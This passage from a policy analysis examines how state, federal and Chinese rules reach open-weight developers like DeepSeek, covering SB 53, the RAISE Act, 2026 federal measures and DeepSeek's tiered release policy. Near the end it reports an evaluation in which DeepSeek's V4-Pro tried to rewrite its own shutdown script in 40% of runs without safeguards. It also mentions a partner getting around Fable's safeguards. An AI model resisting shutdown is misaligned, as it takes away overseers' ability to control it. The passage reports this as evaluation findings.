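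Brundage compared R1 to Sputnik, the first satellite. Sputnik proved that a fairly advanced country could reach orbit if it tried, as others later did, but not that Soviet technology was better overall.

The opposing view is that the leading edge will stay with a few companies because it keeps getting more expensive. Amodei had expected fewer companies to keep up once reasoning training became expensive. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* quotes a speaker at a meeting of Chinese investors who made a similar point. The speaker estimated that followers needed a tenth of pioneers' computing power, but warned that without the pioneers' spending there might be no next step to follow.

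More companies make good reasoning models now than in early 2025, and some of them are closer to the leaders than DeepSeek was then, so Amodei's prediction has not come true in its simple form. But the cost of leading has risen, as he expected. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Bogaart and colleagues found that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The followers' models have also become bigger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, four times as many as R1.

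The two views are compatible because Brundage was writing about how long an ability stays exclusive, and Amodei about who reaches the next one first. Pilz and colleagues had described both effects before R1, and both appear in Epoch's scores. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. By April 2026 anyone could download Kimi K2.6, which scored slightly higher, but OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.5, which scored 158.

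Brundage also thought the United States might build dramatically better models than China if it kept its advantage in computing power and used AI to automate AI research. He added that being second would still bring a country great military and economic power. Companies and criminals can also gain a lot from a model that isn't the best. For example, someone who wants to attack a bank only needs a model that can beat the bank's defences, whether or not a better model exists.

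### How many months a regulator has

For a dangerous ability, the gap is the time between the first closed model that has it and the first copy that anyone can download. The case of Mythos Preview shows how that time can pass:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives access only to selected defenders |
| 23 July | AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 cannot yet do the same |
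| End of August | Planned release of GLM-5.3's weights |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |
| 29 October | Epoch AI publishes its attacks on Firefox |

In the four to five months they had, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Each flaw still needs a fix that users must install, and the Firefox test shows that attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes how a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October strained the specialists who respond to attacks. Lambert saw this as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise, though the disclosures alone do not show how many of the flaws came from open models.

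A regulator has less time than the defenders, because it first has to establish what a model can do. CAISI needed about three weeks to do this for GLM-5.2. With a gap of four to seven months, that leaves roughly three to six months to warn companies, fix public systems or write a rule. Few governments work that fast; the Homeland Security order against DeepSeek, for example, became public 21 months after R1's release.

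A regulator could gain time at the start in two ways. Leading developers finish models before they release them, so a duty to report test results early would let the regulator begin sooner. The regulator could also use the time between a model's launch on its developer's own service and the publication of its weights, a gap that Moonshot and Zhipu now sometimes leave. AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3 and published their results as a warning four days before the planned release of the weights, though they had no power to delay it.

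Not every attacker can run an open model on the day it is released. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, a model of K3's size takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so its users have to own or rent a rack of expensive chips. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to fit on a home computer's graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier. During those months, a government can ask companies that rent out chips to watch for misuse, but it has no similar company to ask once an equally capable model runs on a home computer.

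## Developer laws passed since R1 and which companies they reach

A duty to report test results early would give regulators more time before a dangerous ability spreads to downloadable models. Since R1's release, California and New York have passed laws that impose roughly this duty, and the federal government took three measures in 2026. The state laws do not exempt Chinese companies, but none of the five measures seems to have covered DeepSeek.

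### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* calls it the first enforceable American framework for the most advanced AI.

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply only to large developers:

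| Provision | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report published with each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Reporting critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same |
| Publishing a safety framework and following it | No | Yes |
| Telling the state about risks from internal use | No | Normally every three months |
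| Civil penalty | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

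The definitions could cover DeepSeek. Under them, releasing a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify, so publishing weights counts. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that SB 53 has no express territorial limit, although California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. A release to users in California would give the state an argument that the law applies.

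However, R1 is far below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. V3's training took about a thirtieth of that, and the reasoning stages added almost nothing. A model with V3's 37 billion active parameters would have to process some 450 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, 30 times as many as V3 did. Other Chinese developers were also well below it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about a seventeenth of the threshold. If its successors' training compute grew fourfold a year, they would cross the threshold in early 2028. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts even OpenAI's GPT-5 below it.

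It is unclear whether DeepSeek and its affiliates, including its parent, High-Flyer, have enough revenue to count as large. Revenue is also a poor measure of how widely people use an open model. At R1's launch price, DeepSeek would have to sell about 228 trillion output tokens a year to earn $500 million, and companies that download the weights pay it nothing. A developer could therefore supply many California businesses without earning enough to risk a fine.

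If DeepSeek did cross both thresholds, only California's attorney general could sue it. The maximum penalty per violation is less than a fifth of the cost DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, and the state could collect only if it found money or property it could seize.

The law also does little after a developer publishes weights. The developer must still report incidents, but it can't see what happens on other people's computers. The required security measures apply to unreleased weights, and the law doesn't require anyone to recall a model. The same limits would apply to an American company that published a model above the threshold.

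California's legislators acknowledged this gap in their findings, writing that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Starting in January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can check. R1 shows how hard it is to satisfy both conditions, because a developer knows its training compute in advance but outsiders can test only the finished model.

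### New York's RAISE Act and its clause on distilled models

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute to train. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted if its own compute cost more than $5 million. The distillation provision looked as if it had been written with DeepSeek in mind. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* pointed out that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distillation.

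Even if OpenAI was right, the clause would probably not have applied to R1, because it had four conditions:

1. The teacher had to be above 10^26 operations itself. No known model was that large at the end of 2024, so DeepSeek probably had none to copy.
2. The developer had to use supervised learning, which means training on examples, to make a smaller model with similar abilities. Having another model grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic later accused DeepSeek of doing with Claude, does not obviously fit.
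3. The final training run had to cost more than $5 million at average American cloud prices. V3 qualifies at any price above $1.79 per chip-hour, but R1's reasoning stages, at $294,000, do not qualify by themselves.
4. The duties applied only to a "large developer" that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. DeepSeek's two final runs came to $5.87 million.

The last condition matters most because it would have excluded DeepSeek even if DeepSeek had met the other three. A company would have had no duties until it had trained 17 models as expensive as R1, all distilled from frontier models. The clause would mainly have applied to the cheaper models that OpenAI and Google distil from their own flagships.

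According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the clause was still in the Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend the law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that she had threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, removed the clause and adopted California's definitions. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

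The amendments also removed a ban on releasing a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". That ban mattered most for open-weight models, because developers cannot withdraw the weights after release. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York kept a few rules that California lacks. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. Before offering a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement identifying its owners and contacts, and the regulator will publish a list of the companies that file. The list would help identify developers, at least those willing to register.

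The amended text from the New York State Senate applies the Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. MultiState expected the word "operating" to create a national standard in practice. On paper, it could also cover a very large Chinese model running on a server in Manhattan, but the duties would fall on the model's Chinese developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers. A server owner that only hosts the model would therefore have no duties under the Act, although New York could fine it more easily than the Chinese developer.

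Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether they are covered. Most of these companies probably are not, because the definition of a developer refers to the computing power the company itself used. Anysphere, which built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model, would have to use 10^26 operations of its own to be covered.

### The federal measures of 2026

The federal government began with a voluntary scheme. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed agencies to design a framework for developers of "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted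 partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out a mandatory licence.

This definition avoids the main weakness of compute thresholds, because an efficient model can qualify however little computing went into it. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks, would be an obvious candidate. But a Chinese developer has little reason to give the NSA an unreleased model and faces no penalty for withholding it. American agencies can test the weights once they are public, as CAISI did with R1, but by then attackers can get them too.

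The scheme soon looked less voluntary for American companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide within hours.

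The department most likely relied on export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. They had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many members thought the existing law did not cover it.

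David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the test had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

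R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the letter the preclearance regime that the June order had disclaimed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) similarly criticized the framework, which the administration reportedly finished in August but did not publish.

The letter was the strongest action the United States had taken against any developer's model, but it would not have worked against DeepSeek. Anthropic could withdraw its models because they ran on servers it controlled, and it had strong reasons to obey American officials. R1 came from a Chinese company, and thousands of people already had copies. The letter would also have failed against Anthropic if the company had published Fable 5's weights.

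Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the third measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with Trump on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

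In early December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that the six companies that signed the accord would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The accord is voluntary and applies only to those six. The White House was also considering making it legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and a binding version might apply to more companies.

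### Which measures reach DeepSeek

| Measure | Could it cover DeepSeek on paper? | Does R1 meet the threshold? | Can a government collect a penalty? | What remains once weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | No | Unlikely | Incident reports |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Yes | Probably not, even as a distilled model | Unlikely | Incident reports |
| RAISE Act, amended | Yes | No | Unlikely | Incident reports |
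| Federal access framework | Yes, if DeepSeek volunteers | Unknown, because the test is secret | There is none | Officials can test a copy |
| June letter to Anthropic | No | No threshold | Not from DeepSeek | Nothing |
| White House Accord | No | No threshold | There is none | Nothing |

Only the letter and the accord single out American companies, and neither is a law. The two state laws apply to anyone who trains a large enough model and offers it in the state. In practice they mainly reach American companies, because most companies above their thresholds are American and a state can realistically punish only a company with assets or business there. The EU has the same problem enforcing its AI Act.

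A general law could cover DeepSeek if the state lowered the compute threshold or gave duties to hosting companies. Rewriting the definitions would not help the state collect fines from DeepSeek, though, because the company would still have no assets the state could seize.

### The argument from R1 against developer obligations

Opponents of developer obligations see this imbalance as a reason not to have them. They argue that R1 proved a company outside American law can come close to the frontier, so rules that bind only American companies slow those companies down while their rivals carry on. In their view, customers then move to foreign models, which may have weaker safeguards, and the United States loses both its lead and some of the safety the rules were meant to provide.

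Versions of this argument shaped the debate over whether the federal government should pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing such laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. On 11 December Trump issued an executive order that, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), aims to ensure that the United States "wins the AI race" by pre-empting or penalising burdensome state rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

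The political fund Leading the Future had already announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who was running for Congress. Newsio's *Here’s what’s in the RAISE Act* (2025) quotes Bores responding that his opponents wanted no "regulation whatsoever".

By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to pre-empt state laws, but Cooley noted that both states' laws remained in force until Congress or the courts acted. In June, Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) used the same argument against the administration, warning that federal limits on new models could slow American innovation and "hand Chinese rivals a victory" in developing and selling competing models. OpenAI had just confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

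Gomes (2026) uses R1 to argue in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments limit access to open models without offering a supervised alternative, users turn to unofficial channels and to providers outside Western rules. He cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

That is reasonable evidence that people get around bans on use. It has little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't take any model away from anyone. Gomes also favours regulating AI. He proposes safeguards built into chips and an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

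The timing also counts against the claim that developer laws drive customers abroad. Downloads of DeepSeek's models rose sharply in 2025, before any such American law had taken effect. Price and the freedom to customise a model explain that growth better than regulation does. Airbnb, for example, runs its own altered copies of Alibaba's Qwen, which it could not do with a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

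### Costs in money and costs in time

Whether a law slows American companies depends on what it requires, and SB 53 mainly requires documents. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law adds work for them only where it requires more than they were already doing.

If a company employed 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each, which is probably a generous estimate, it would spend $25 million a year. That is 0.5% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the same team would cost 5% of revenue, a real burden if it needed that many people. Developers with less revenue have only light duties, and most open-weight start-ups competing directly with DeepSeek are probably in this group or below the compute threshold.

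The two states' laws also cause little delay, because a developer can publish the required report on the day it releases the model and does not need approval first. Cooley notes that the amended RAISE Act, like California's law, does not require an audit.

Bores argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom* that common minimum standards can help careful companies, because competitors can no longer gain by skipping safety steps. This works among American companies but does little to protect them from a Chinese competitor that ignores the standards. Two sets of state rules could still be a nuisance, though the Carnegie Endowment (2026) saw New York's law as harmonising with California's rather than adding to a patchwork of state laws.

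Delays are a more serious problem. Open models trail the leaders by about three or four months on popular indexes, so a 30-day wait could use up a quarter to a third of the lead. The loss might be smaller if developers did their own testing during the wait. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days in June, the month Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.2. Customers didn't need to turn to a Chinese company because they had American alternatives, including GPT-5.5, but they might have done so if the government had treated every American developer the same way.

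The competitiveness argument is therefore weak against the state laws its advocates have fought hardest, but much stronger against the federal interventions. Those interventions came from an administration that had promised not to hold the industry back.

### What domestic rules can still achieve

US obligations are still worth having if the most capable models are made in the US. The three leading developers are American, so rules that bind them cover new dangers where they are most likely to appear first. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) explains that governing individual models this way works only as long as powerful closed models stay ahead of open ones, on which safeguards are harder to maintain.

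Goemans and colleagues warn that extra computing when a model is used can narrow the gap. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The comparison covers only some tests, and the owner of a closed model can also have it use more tokens. They want governments to keep rules for models, oversee cloud services and make society more resilient to attacks.

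The best reason to regulate leading AI developers that others will soon copy is to get early warning, like the months defenders had after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. California's SB 53 could give the state some notice even before a model launches, because it requires large developers to report on risks from using their models internally.

But the law is not designed to use that information quickly. A developer normally reports every three months, so an assessment completed just after one report might not reach the state until most of the lead had gone. Only officials with a specific need to know may see these reports, and a bank or hospital might never hear of the danger.

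Trump's June order is better suited to this purpose. It calls for early access for the government and a clearinghouse where agencies and companies check software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. These measures would be useful even if a Chinese developer published an equally capable model a few months later.

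### Extending the rules to foreign developers

New York's registration rule shows how a state could use access to its market to put pressure on foreign developers. To sell its hosted service there, a Chinese company that crossed both thresholds would have to file a statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This pressure works only if the company values those customers. The rule does not affect downloaded copies unless the state extends some duties to the American companies that host them. Those companies could test a model, monitor its use and report incidents, but they could not change how its developer had trained it.

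An international agreement could go further, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers the more ambitious forms unlikely. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues reply in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that rivals have checked each other before, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. The largest AI data centres would be similarly hard to hide, but V3's cluster of 2,048 chips would not be, since it probably drew only two or three megawatts. Inspectors could therefore verify a limit on the largest training runs more easily than a limit on models like R1.

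### Amodei's proposals for American legislation

Amodei has proposed stricter requirements for his own company and its competitors than the state laws impose. In a June 2026 essay, published days before the Commerce Department's letter, he wrote that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against arbitrary or politically motivated decisions, and Rozenshtein thought the letter lacked such protection. In September he called for the industry to slow its progress, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind broadly agreed.

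In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined legislation for frontier developers. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

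A law of this kind would not bind a developer training its models in China. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei had written in September that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down. In his approach, Chinese developers determine how much time American companies have for safety. Export controls, which he defended after R1's release, are meant to increase that time by holding Chinese companies back.

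The wait of 60 to 90 days is long compared with the American lead it depends on. Evaluators put that lead at four to seven months in hacking, so the wait equals about 30% to 75% of it. The lead would not necessarily shrink by that much, because American companies could keep working by other means during the wait. Chinese developers also learn from American models and research, so they might have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. But the wait would apply again with each much stronger model, and the losses could add up.

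Sacks dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company wants rules to protect it from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic could afford the outside testing more easily than a start-up could, but the delay would hurt the leading companies most and help competitors, including Chinese developers that the law would not bind.

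## China's own controls on DeepSeek and other open-weight developers

Officials in Beijing can order DeepSeek to keep a model's weights private, which officials in Washington, Sacramento and Brussels cannot do. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, has no doubt that China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, through the law or by other means. The government nevertheless allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and its existing AI rules mostly concern what chatbots tell people in China.

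### Rules written for chatbots

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices the country's internet, is also its main regulator of generative AI. When China published its national AI plan in 2017, the Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the work and the CAC played only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In July 2023, after ChatGPT made generated text a matter of public opinion, the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services.

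The measures apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, sound or video to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC. Under the content tests in a February 2024 technical standard, providers needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was not supposed to answer, and could refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. Most of the risks on the standard's list concerned political content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of people's rights.

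These rules cover DeepSeek's own chat service but largely not the downloadable files, because the measures leave out organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in China. A Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on R1 has to register the chatbot, but someone who downloads R1 in Germany or runs it privately in Shanghai doesn't have to register anything.

Some of the political control still reaches those users because it is trained into the weights. The measures do not limit hacking in the same way. A model that refuses to discuss Tibet can pass the content tests even if it is very good at breaking into networks.

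### What Xi Jinping said in July 2026

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called on his audience to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster thinks the listeners who took this as a decision in favour of open weights read too much into one line. Xi then spoke about awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about open source also goes back to the 2017 plan, which officials drafted before large language models existed. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them.

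Beijing has good reasons to let the releases continue. Open models have put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They undercut expensive American services. They also attract investors and staff to start-ups, and users who run a model on their own hardware don't use the developer's scarce chips.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this calculation. The most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to reach many Chinese citizens would have to go through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. He thinks a threat to China's own computer systems is more likely to change it. Shortly before he wrote in mid-August, American and British evaluators had rated Kimi K3 well behind the best American models at hacking.

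That reassurance did not last long, because Zhipu's GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits, was due for release two weeks later. Hackers broke into South Korean banks that autumn, and Chinese banks are exposed to the same kind of attack, so the Chinese government has its own reasons to worry about downloadable models. Alibaba and Tencent, like Moonshot, have announced steps to reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models, according to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026). It is not known whether officials asked them to.

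### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes how the draft would treat different ways of supplying a model:

| Way of supplying the technology | Treatment in the draft |
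|---|---|
| Deploying a restricted model overseas | Covered |
| Foreign users reaching a model through a website, app or API | Not covered |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Open-source exports | Simplified licensing |

The 2023 measures regulate the hosted service and mostly don't cover the weights. The export draft would require permission to transfer a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use a Chinese chatbot freely.

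People disagree about how much this would change. The proposal worried foreign companies and researchers that depend on Chinese models. The ministry replied that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is showing that it could cut off the supply, but is not doing so.

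The exemption for public technology protects R1, V3 and anything else already online. A new model's weights are not public until the developer publishes them, so if the model involves a listed technology, the first upload could be an export that needs a licence, even if a simplified one. Chinese officials could then formally refuse permission before a release, a power no American or European regulator has over a Chinese model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

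So far the draft has not visibly slowed developers. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks later. Licensing would not necessarily make releases safer. Officials could refuse a licence to keep a valuable method from American competitors, yet approve a model that is good at hacking. The ministry has not made clear how it would weigh protecting methods against preventing misuse.

### DeepSeek's policy of 3 December

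On the evening of 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its own policy on "systemic risk", a term that the EU AI Act also uses. The next day Guancha found that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. Guancha gave no reason, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek has dropped the policy, is revising it or simply moved the file. Users had saved copies, and press accounts of the text agree on the main provisions.

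DeepSeek begins by restating its commitment to open weights. It then names four areas of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, meaning persuasion or deception on a large scale or of important decision-makers
- loss of control, which The Beijing News' *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026) defines as people no longer being able to reliably steer, modify or shut down a model

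These are nearly the same four areas as in the EU's code of practice, which DeepSeek had not signed by early 2026. The policy may be partly a response to the EU.

For each area, evaluators ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model that is able to deceive people may have no tendency to do so. DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers, separately for each area. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

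| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest downloadable model | Pass the normal assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest downloadable model, but below the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, safeguards, tests without the server's filters, consideration of a staged release, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis must find a documented safety margin |

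A red line is a level of danger that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha, DeepSeek has five red lines across the four areas, and each depends on where the model runs, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

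DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the weights separately, so it could sell access to an L3 model through its API while keeping the weights private, as OpenAI does with its best models. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) points out that foreign users might then have to choose between downloading an older model and using the hosted version. This would be awkward for American or European companies, since the hosted service is the part of DeepSeek's business that worries their governments most.

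Before DeepSeek publishes a model, it must also test the model without the filters on its servers, which made R1 much safer. But an attacker can also retrain a model to stop refusing, as the cheap modifications to Zhipu's model showed. A realistic test would let the evaluators do the same. Under the policy, however, DeepSeek should prefer safeguards that still work after release, which would favour removing a dangerous skill over teaching the model to refuse.

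### How the tiers move

The tiers do not depend on training compute, so they can cover an efficient model like R1. DeepSeek can also apply them before it releases the weights, which is earlier than any outside regulator could test R1.

The tiers are relative to other models' capabilities, which is a weakness. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed one scores 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 65 is in L2. If Moonshot then publishes a model that scores 70, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and needs only the normal assessment, even though it is as dangerous as before.

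The sensible argument for this rule is that once attackers can download a better model, a slightly worse one adds little to what they can do, and defenders also benefit from models they can run themselves. But the rule lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Several models of similar strength may also do more damage together than one, for example if some are cheaper to run or easier to modify. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since its evaluators have to record a model's cumulative contribution to a risk as well as its marginal one.

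DeepSeek's V4 Pro would probably be in L1 for hacking when compared with the open models of late 2026, since Zhipu and Moonshot have published stronger ones. The strictest tier might rarely apply to anyone, because open models still trail the best closed models at hacking. R1 might have been in L2 or even L3 for some risks when it came out, but nobody published the comparisons needed to tell.

Placing a model in L3 also requires good measurements of the leading closed models. Such measurements are hard to get from mainland China, as DeepSeek found when it compared R1 with o1. If DeepSeek has to guess how well rival models perform at hacking or biology, it could easily put its model in the wrong tier.

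### Who checks DeepSeek

DeepSeek's new internal AI ethics committee must approve the publication of any weights in L2 or above. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) reports that the committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and can invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews adds that the teams that evaluate safety must be independent of those that manage releases. However, some of the committee members who vote on releases also work on the product.

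The committee may not be entirely voluntary, because China's 2023 rules on ethics reviews in science and technology require organisations doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas to have such a committee, with at least seven members. DeepSeek set its own tiers and conditions for publishing weights, and these are voluntary, like the White House Accord that six American companies signed in September.

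The policy does not define several important terms exactly. It sets no numerical limits, and experts decide how large a safety margin must be. DeepSeek does not promise to publish the full analysis behind an L3 release. Outsiders would see the model card, a short description that accompanies each model. In it, DeepSeek must confirm that it completed the assessment, summarise the results and explain its decision to publish. This is an improvement on September 2025, when Digitimes relayed a report that DeepSeek had quietly finished an evaluation of frontier risks without disclosing what it covered.

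DeepSeek also intends to forbid harmful uses in its licences and terms of use, although criminals would ignore these terms. This would be a change, because the MIT licence it has used for most of its weights puts no limits on use.

刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with business. DeepSeek's December policy resembles the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, but the California law lets the state sue a company that breaks its own framework. No regulator has said it will hold DeepSeek to its policy, and the document's removal after a day shows how easily the company could change it.

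### Concordia AI's evaluation

DeepSeek did let outsiders examine one model. It commissioned Concordia AI to assess the systemic risks of V4-Pro-0813, a version of V4, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. ChinaTechNews reports that in tests of loss of control, the model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down 40% of the time without the provider's safeguards and 12% of the time with them.

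The higher figure is the relevant one for anyone who runs the downloaded weights, but such rates depend heavily on the test. A model may edit a shutdown script because it has a task to finish and nobody told it to leave the script alone. That is a fault, but a less alarming one than disobeying a clear instruction. The result also reflects what the model tends to do, and is only weak evidence of whether it could escape control on a well-protected system.

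Concordia is not fully independent, since it worked for DeepSeek on this evaluation and helped write the framework behind DeepSeek's red lines. But it published an unfavorable result, which suggests that DeepSeek did not choose it only to get praise. The timing is a bigger problem. If the number in the model's name stands for 13 August, the results came out more than three months after that version was finished. The December policy would require DeepSeek to do the testing before a release, but not to hire an outside evaluator.

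### The talks between the United States and China

An agreement between the two governments could in principle bind developers in both countries. They discussed AI at two summits in autumn 2026, with these results:

| Month | Subject | What is known |
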